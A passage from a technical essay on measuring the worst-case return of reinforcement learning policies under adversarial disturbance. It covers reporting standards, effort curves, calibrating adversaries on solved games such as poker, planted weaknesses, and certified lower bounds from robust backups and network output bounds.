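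Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for every adversary, which limits how much chance can lower the worst result. Of Advis's lowest results, the one on Walker2d varied most between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,463 and a standard error of about 46. Even if all 2,328 adversaries had been equally strong, the lowest average would have been only about 160 points too low, which is less than Advis's 531-point lead over PA-ATLA there.

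### What a report should contain

A reader can interpret a found return only by knowing what the adversaries could do and how hard the tester tried. Carlini and colleagues recommend stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, along with every setting of every attack and how the researchers chose it. They also ask for the undisturbed score, the code and the trained model. For the 20 adversaries in the example, the main entries might look like this:

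| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | Final version, exploration noise off, input normalization frozen |
| Undisturbed return | 3,300 over 1,000 episodes |
| Disturbance set | Each normalized reading may change by up to 0.075 at every step |
| Access | Policy weights during the adversaries' training; the true state during runs |
| Adversaries | 8 Robust Sarsa, 6 SA-RL and 6 PA-AD, with settings drawn at random from listed ranges |
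| Compute | Up to 2 million steps each, about 10 CPU-hours in total, including failed runs |
| Selection | Lowest average over 50 episodes, then 1,000 new episodes |
| Result | The worst-case return is at most 510, with 95% confidence |

Writing the last row as "500 ± 10" would suggest that the worst case is unlikely to be below 490, and the test provides no evidence for that. The confidence level covers only the randomness of the episodes, not the chance that a better adversary exists.

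A large number of adversaries can also make a test look more thorough than it is. Carlini and colleagues advise against long tables of nearly identical attacks and prefer a short list of different ones, each tuned to the defense. By that standard, 2,328 adversaries from three attack families search a fairly narrow range of attacks in depth. Carlini and colleagues also warn that following their recommendations is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test, so a report that covers every item may still describe a weak attack.

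Reporting results at several disturbance limits helps readers whose own limit is different. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, Advis's lowest return on Walker2d fell from 3,190 at a limit of 0.05 to 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1. Reporting several limits also helps check the attack. An adversary can do everything at a higher limit that it could do at a lower one, so if the lowest return rises with the limit, the search at the higher limit has failed to find the worst attack.

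Publishing the return from every episode is also useful. Andam and colleagues' software saves these returns along with the random seeds, so a reader can calculate an ordinary mean even where the paper gives an interquartile mean. A report that compares training methods should repeat the whole test on several policies per method, find the lowest return for each policy, and then average these lowest returns for each method.

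### Curves of return against effort

The report should include a curve of how the lowest return falls as the tester puts in more effort. One version plots it against the training steps of each adversary, and another against the number of adversaries. For the second, the order in which the tester happened to train them shouldn't matter, so each point should be an average over all possible subsets. Take the four adversaries from an earlier example, which left returns of 710, 700, 690 and 420:

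| Adversaries trained | Average lowest return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 630 |
| 2 | 557 |
| 3 | 488 |
| 4 | 420 |

The curve is still falling by almost 70 points per adversary, so four adversaries are clearly too few. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar test for training length, doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the attack doesn't improve. A steep curve, or an attack that improves when the steps are doubled, is good evidence that the adversaries haven't reached the worst case.

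A flat curve is much harder to interpret. Fitting a smooth function to it can estimate the level at which it would settle, but that level is at best the limit of one search procedure, and the worst-case return may be far lower. On Walker2d, for example, even a flat curve for the SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries against PA-ATLA would have ended more than 2,100 points above the return under the Robust Sarsa attack.

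Extrapolation can fail even within a single procedure. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces an attack that lowers the return from 500 to 100, and all the others settle at 500. After 200 runs there is an 82% chance that none has produced it, in which case the curve is flat at 500. We could then conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of such runs would push the return below 500, but not how far below 500 those runs would push it, or what a different kind of adversary could achieve.

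Curves of training steps have the same weakness. Examples are the two-step problem, where the adversary got stuck, and the cyclic attack on KataGo, which suddenly succeeded late in training.

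## Checking what the test adversaries miss

A tester can learn more about what the adversaries miss by running the same kind of adversary on problems whose worst case is known. The return under an adversary is an upper limit on the worst-case return, and for some policies a tester can also prove a lower limit.

### Calibration on solved problems

To calibrate an adversary-training method, a tester runs it with its usual settings and budget against a frozen policy whose exact worst-case return is known. The result is the share of the possible damage that the method finds:

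[J(π, none) − J(π, ν̂)] / [J(π, none) − V(π)],

where J(π, none) is the undisturbed return. In the two-step example, the greedy adversary does 3 of a possible 9 points of damage to the fast policy, or 33%, and 2 of a possible 3 to the careful policy, or 67%. The share depends on the policy, so a tester should calibrate on several. For the same reason, dividing the damage found on a new policy by a share measured on an old one doesn't give the true damage.

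Small card and dice games have exact answers, like the linear-quadratic systems described earlier, but they are harder tests because the adversary has to plan and cope with hidden information. Timbers and colleagues used these games to test a measure they call approximate exploitability. Exact exploitability depends on how much a best-responding opponent could win from a policy in each of the game's two seats. Approximate exploitability uses a learned opponent instead, so it is a lower bound on the exact value, apart from sampling error.

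Their opponent combines search with learning and works as follows:

1. Before each move, it calculates how likely the policy is to hold each possible hand. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally common, and the policy bets with 90% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones. After a bet, the chance of a strong hand is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.
2. It draws a hand from these probabilities and simulates play from there, using the frozen policy to choose the policy's moves. A neural network suggests its own moves and estimates the result wherever the simulation stops early.
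3. It repeats this 800 times and bases its move on how often the search tried each option.
4. It trains the network to predict the search's choices and the final results, which improves later searches.

The opponent never uses the policy's real cards in its search. If it did, it would win more than any permitted opponent could, and the policy would look worse than it is.

The table below compares the opponent's total winnings over both seats with the exact maximum. Leduc poker is a miniature form of poker, and A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

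| Game | Policy attacked | Opponent's estimates stored in | Found | Exact | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | Table | 1.52 | 1.56 | 97% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | Neural network | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | Neural network | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | Table | 4.72 | 4.74 | 99.6% |
| Leduc poker | Random | Neural network | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
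| Leduc poker | A2C | Neural network | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |

The difference between the exact and found totals is the sum of the two seats' shortfalls. For the random policy in Leduc poker, the shortfall is 0.02 with a table and 0.67 with a neural network, so nearly all of the 0.67 comes from the network's approximation.

These shares probably show the method at its best, because Timbers and colleagues tuned its settings on small games of this kind. The number of simulations had a very large effect. They didn't tune the method for chess and Go because each run in those games used 68 specialized processors for a day. A tester should calibrate with the same settings and effort that the real test will use.

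The same experiments show that a strong player can be a weak adversary. CFR+, an algorithm that computes almost unbeatable strategies, won only 30% of what was possible against the A2C policy in Leduc poker. Its strategy protects it against every opponent but isn't tailored to exploit a particular one. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, random play is unbeatable but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

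### Calibration results get worse on larger problems

Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, tested a more ordinary adversary, a DQN agent trained from scratch. DQN learns the value of each action from stored experience. They generated two small games at random and calculated an optimal policy for each, so they knew exactly how much a best response could win. They then trained the DQN agent against these policies for 30,000 episodes.

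In the smaller game, with three states, three actions per player and three steps, the agent won an average of 0.269 of a possible 0.296. In the larger game, with six of each, it won an average of 0.049 of a possible 0.131. Each average covers 1,000 episodes, with a standard error of about 0.03 in the smaller game and 0.04 in the larger. The shortfall of 0.027 in the smaller game could therefore be noise, while the shortfall of 0.082 in the larger game is about two standard errors. The true shortfalls may be larger, because Ding and colleagues reported the best stretch of each agent's training.

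A miss of this size can make a policy look harder to exploit than it is. In the larger game, the same kind of adversary won 0.148 from a policy trained with the researchers' own method, Nash DQN. That is only 0.017 more than the 0.131 a best response would win from an optimal policy, so the Nash DQN policy looks almost unexploitable. But the adversary won about 0.08 less than a best response would against the optimal policy, and it may have fallen as far short against the Nash DQN policy.

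In some larger games, we can put a lower bound on the damage an adversary misses without solving the game exactly. If a game treats both players alike, an opponent that copies the policy breaks even on average, so a best response must do at least that well. On the Atari game Boxing, the DQN adversaries lost to one Nash DQN policy by about 75 points per game, even in their best stretch, so they missed at least that much damage. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their adversaries are weaker than a best response, but they also take the result as a sign that the policy is hard to exploit.

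### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers had to estimate exploitability before general learning methods could do it. Calculating an exact best response is barely feasible in two-player limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰. In 2016, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling proposed local best response, a method that needs less computation. It estimates which cards the policy probably holds, then looks only a short way ahead. It values each of its own possible bets by assuming that the policy will simply call from then on.

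Local best response beat a surprising number of winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and later researchers used it as a stand-in for the exact best response. But versions limited to folding and calling sometimes won more than versions that could also choose from many bet sizes. A true best response never does worse with more options, so in those cases the versions with more bet sizes had fallen short of it.

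Timbers and colleagues compared local best response with their own method in no-limit hold'em with four betting options. They attacked three simple policies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly, in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game:

| Policy | Exact exploitability | Found by search plus learning | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
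| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response did well against the policy that always calls because its assumption about that policy was exactly right. Beating the random policy requires planning several moves ahead, which local best response doesn't do. Neither method is better overall, but the higher of the two results is at least 98.9% for every policy. This supports the earlier advice to run several kinds of attack on the same policy.

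### When several learners agree

The exact worst case is unavailable for most policies of practical interest, so researchers often check whether different adversaries reach similar results. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) studied populations of up to 10,000 agents that share one policy and asked how much a single agent could gain by deviating from it. They trained the deviating agent with three methods and reported the highest gain: two policy-gradient methods, REINFORCE and PPO, and a greedy method that looks one step ahead. PPO and the greedy method each reached at least 97% of REINFORCE's gain on two tasks and at least 94% on the third.

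Taking the highest gain is sensible, since each result is a lower limit on the true maximum. In one caption, they call the resulting limit tight, but agreement between the learners doesn't establish that, because they were compared only with each other. They could have checked the limit directly in their Ising task, where each agent makes a single choice between two actions. Trying both actions in each situation would give the best response, up to sampling noise.

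Agreement between learners is weak evidence that they have found the worst attack, because they can all miss the same attacks. Suppose each of three learners finds the worst attack on 72% of policies. If they fail independently, all three miss it on only 0.28³, or about 2%, of policies. But suppose none of the three can find the worst attack on 20% of policies, and each finds it on 90% of the rest. Each learner still succeeds on 72% of policies, but all three miss the worst attack on about 20%.

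Repeating one method is even weaker evidence. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program modeled on AlphaZero and attacked copies saved at different points. Their adversary learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training updates, but not those saved after 100,000 or more, and repeat runs gave similar results. The program could be beaten, though, since even with search it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against the later copies.

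Changing one training setting can rule out only one explanation for a weak adversary. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained DQN adversaries against a frozen program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In the three-player version, the adversaries won about 0.25 units per round, with similar results in all three seats. Adversaries with hidden layers four times as large won no more, so network size probably did not limit them. They could still have explored too little or stopped at a local optimum, so Dewey and colleagues are right to call their result a lower bound.

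### Planting a known weakness

A tester can also create a known weakness in the policy under test and see whether the adversaries find it. For a walking robot, this could work as follows:

1. Choose a situation that rarely arises without an adversary but that permitted pushes can cause, such as leaning 10 degrees to the left at full speed.
2. Change a copy of the policy so that it switches off the motors in that situation. Check that its undisturbed return stays about the same.
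3. Write a fixed sequence of pushes that causes the situation, and measure the return. Suppose it is 300. This is an upper limit on the changed policy's worst-case return.
4. Train adversaries against the changed policy with the usual settings and budget, giving them no hint about the weakness.
5. Count how many lower the return to about 300 or less.

An adversary passes if it finds a different attack that is at least as damaging. If ten out of ten adversaries pass, the method's success rate on this weakness is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. If none pass, the rate is at most 26%, with the same confidence.

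The tester should plant some weaknesses that are harder to find than others. Suppose an untrained adversary pushes left or right at random. If a weakness appears only after 5 pushes to the left in a row, a random sequence of 5 pushes triggers it about 3% of the time. If it takes 20 pushes, the chance is about one in a million, and the adversary may never find the weakness unless shorter sequences also do some damage. The tester can increase the length until the adversaries start to miss the weakness, which shows roughly how well hidden a weakness can be before the method fails to find it.

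A method that fails to find a planted weakness can miss damage of that size. Success is less informative, because the policy's natural weaknesses may be harder to find. A tester can instead use a policy with a known natural weakness, such as the ATLA policy on Ant, where PA-AD reduced the return to 220 while SA-RL left it at 3,765. A new method that can't get the return well below 3,765 on that policy isn't ready for policies whose weaknesses are unknown.

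### Calculating the worst case exactly

When the system has few enough states and actions to list, a tester doesn't need a trained adversary. Suppose the adversary chooses the transition probabilities independently for each state and action, from a set P(s, a). Let v(s) be an estimate of the policy's worst-case return from state s. A robust backup, written T, replaces it with

(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

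where the inner sum runs over the next states s′. The adversary picks the worst probabilities for one step, and v supplies the value of everything afterward. As Wang and colleagues explain, T is a contraction, which here means that it shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates by at least a factor of γ. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single answer, vπ, from any starting estimate. Averaging vπ over the starting states gives V(π).

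The tester can also tell how far away the answer is. Let Δ be the residual, the largest change that one more backup would make in any state. With ‖·‖ for the largest difference over all states,

‖v − vπ‖ ≤ ‖v − Tv‖ + ‖Tv − Tvπ‖ ≤ Δ + γ‖v − vπ‖,

so the error is at most Δ/(1 − γ). If Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is at most 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns can be as high as 100, so this is an error of at most 1% of the range. Starting from zero, at most 459 rounds of backups are needed to reach it.

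Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it starts upright and nothing after a fall, with γ = 0.9, and the adversary can raise the chance of falling to 0.1 per step. Starting from zero, the estimate for the upright state rises to 1, then 1.81, then 2.47, and reaches 4.62 after ten backups. Another backup would change it by 0.12, so the error is at most 0.12/(1 − 0.9) = 1.2. The exact answer is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26, so the actual error is 0.64. Because no reward is negative, the estimates rise toward the exact answer, and each one is a certified lower bound on the worst-case value.

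If the robot's mass is unknown but constant, assuming that the adversary chooses independently for each state and action lets it change the mass at every step. The calculation then gives a valid lower bound on V(π), but the bound may be far too low.

Wang and colleagues used robust backups to compute the exact optimum for small random problems, 50 for each setup, and the difference between that optimum and the cost DRPG found shrank to zero. This comparison tests the policy and the adversary together, so their errors could in principle cancel, because a poor policy raises the cost found and a weak adversary lowers it. Running robust backups with the policy held fixed would measure the adversary's shortfall alone.

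### Why a learned critic gives no such guarantee

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a neural network that estimates v, by reducing the same kind of residual. But the error limit doesn't apply to this training, because it requires the largest residual over all states, computed with an exact minimum over the adversary's choices. Training reduces the average residual over the states in the data, using sampled transitions and often only a rough search for the worst disturbance.

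The average residual can be small even when the largest is large. Suppose a critic's squared residual averages 0.0001 over a million states. If all the states had equal residuals, each would be 0.01. But the average would be the same if one state had a residual of 10 and the rest had none. With γ = 0.99, the limit on the error would then be 1,000, which is useless when returns can't exceed 100. That state may never have appeared in training, but the adversary may be able to force the robot into it.

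### Certificates from bounds on network outputs

For observation attacks, a tester can sometimes prove that no permitted false reading will change the policy's action. The simplest method passes a range through the network instead of a single reading. Suppose one unit calculates 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Its result must lie between 2(0.9) − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2(1.1) − 0.4 = 1.8. Repeating this layer by layer gives lower and upper limits on every action's score.

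The limits are valid but may be loose, because the method doesn't track how units depend on each other. If two units both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But if x can vary by ε in each direction, the method gives a range of −2ε to 2ε. Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turn these limits into a certificate for a whole run in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the paper that introduced Radial. At each step, they keep every action whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit of any action, since a false reading might make the policy choose it. They then follow every possible sequence of these actions and take the lowest total reward, which they call the absolute worst-case reward. This is a proven lower limit on the run's total reward if the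 policy and the environment are both deterministic. But the search may be very long, since two possible actions at each of 80 steps give 2⁸⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also propose the greedy worst-case reward, a score that takes one run to compute instead of an exponential search. At each step, it follows only the action that the policy's network rates lowest among those that remain possible. The result isn't a certificate because, like the greedy adversary in the two-step example, this method may miss the sequence of actions that does the most damage overall. The score can also be too pessimistic, because the loose limits may include actions that no false reading could cause.

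They compared the greedy score with the certificate on the opening 80 frames of the Atari game Freeway, counting how often the policy scored. The results matched at three attack sizes. At two others, they matched in 37 of 40 episodes, and in the remaining three the greedy score included a point that the certificate couldn't guarantee. That is good agreement for an estimate, but the search covered only a short stretch of one game, and a lower limit must never be too high.

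### Certificates from reachability analysis

Reachability analysis can provide certificates for robots, which have continuous states, and for adversaries that push the robot instead of falsifying its sensor readings. It starts from the range of possible initial states and calculates a range that contains every state the system could reach after one step under any permitted disturbance, then repeats this for each later step. Adding up the lowest reward in each range gives a lower bound on the worst-case return.

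These ranges can grow much faster than the true ones. Suppose a machine's position changes by x′ = x + u + w, where the policy applies the correction u = −0.2x and the adversary's push w is at most 0.1 in either direction. Substituting for u gives x′ = 0.8x + w, so the width of the range of possible positions is multiplied by 0.8 at each step and then grows by 0.2. If the starting position is known exactly, the width never exceeds 1. A crude calculation that treats x and u as unrelated multiplies the width by 1.2 at each step before adding 0.2. It gives a width of 5.2 after 10 steps and about 9,100 after 50, which makes the certificate too loose to be useful. Better methods track how u depends on x, but this takes more computation and is harder when the policy is a large neural network.

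### Bracketing the worst case

Together, a certificate L and a found return enclose the worst case:

L ≤ V(π) ≤ J(π, ν̂).

The shortfall is therefore at most J(π, ν̂) − L, the found return minus the certified lower bound. New adversaries alone can't provide this upper limit. The certificate and the found return must use the same policy, disturbance set and definition of return, and the found return needs a margin for sampling error.

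In practice the bracket is often too wide to be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues tested policies for Atari games against false images that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The attack was a ten-step PGD that tries to change the policy's action at every frame. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Game | Policy | Undisturbed | Under PGD | Greedy worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
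| Pong | A3C, no robust training | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| BankHeist | Radial-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 852 |
| RoadRunner | Radial-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

The certificate can never be higher than the greedy score, because the full search includes the greedy sequence. For the A3C policy in Pong, the certificate is therefore at most −21, the lowest possible score, while the policy still scored a perfect 21 under the PGD attack. These two scores span the game's whole range, so they don't show whether the policy is robust and the bounds are loose, or the policy is fragile and PGD is a weak attack. Both could be partly true, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe this kind of PGD attack as weak.

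The Radial rows look much better, but the greedy score isn't a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case return. For Radial-DQN in RoadRunner, it is even higher than the return under attack. That difference is within the noise, but the greedy method doesn't rule out a real one.

The bracket closes when the output bounds rule out every action except the one the agent would normally take, at every step of a run. The adversary then can't change any of the agent's actions, so in a deterministic game the worst-case return for that run equals the undisturbed return. SA-DQN came close in Pong, where the share of steps with a provably unchanged action rounds to 100%. A somewhat lower share guarantees much less, because one changed action early in a run can alter everything after it. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN's share was 60% and its greedy score was zero.

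A tester can narrow the bracket from above with stronger adversaries and from below with tighter bounds. Developers can also train the policy to have tight bounds, as Radial does. A weak adversary can produce a high found return but not a high certificate, because the certificate is a lower limit on V(π) for every policy. The certificate therefore stays valid even when the policy was chosen for having the highest one.

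Even a wide bracket may be enough to show which of two policies has the better worst case. Suppose policy A has a certificate of 620 and a found return of 900, while policy B has a certificate of 100 and a found return of 600. A's worst case is at least 620 and B's is at most 600, so A's is better whatever the adversaries missed. If B's found return were 700, the ranges would overlap and the bounds wouldn't show which policy is better.
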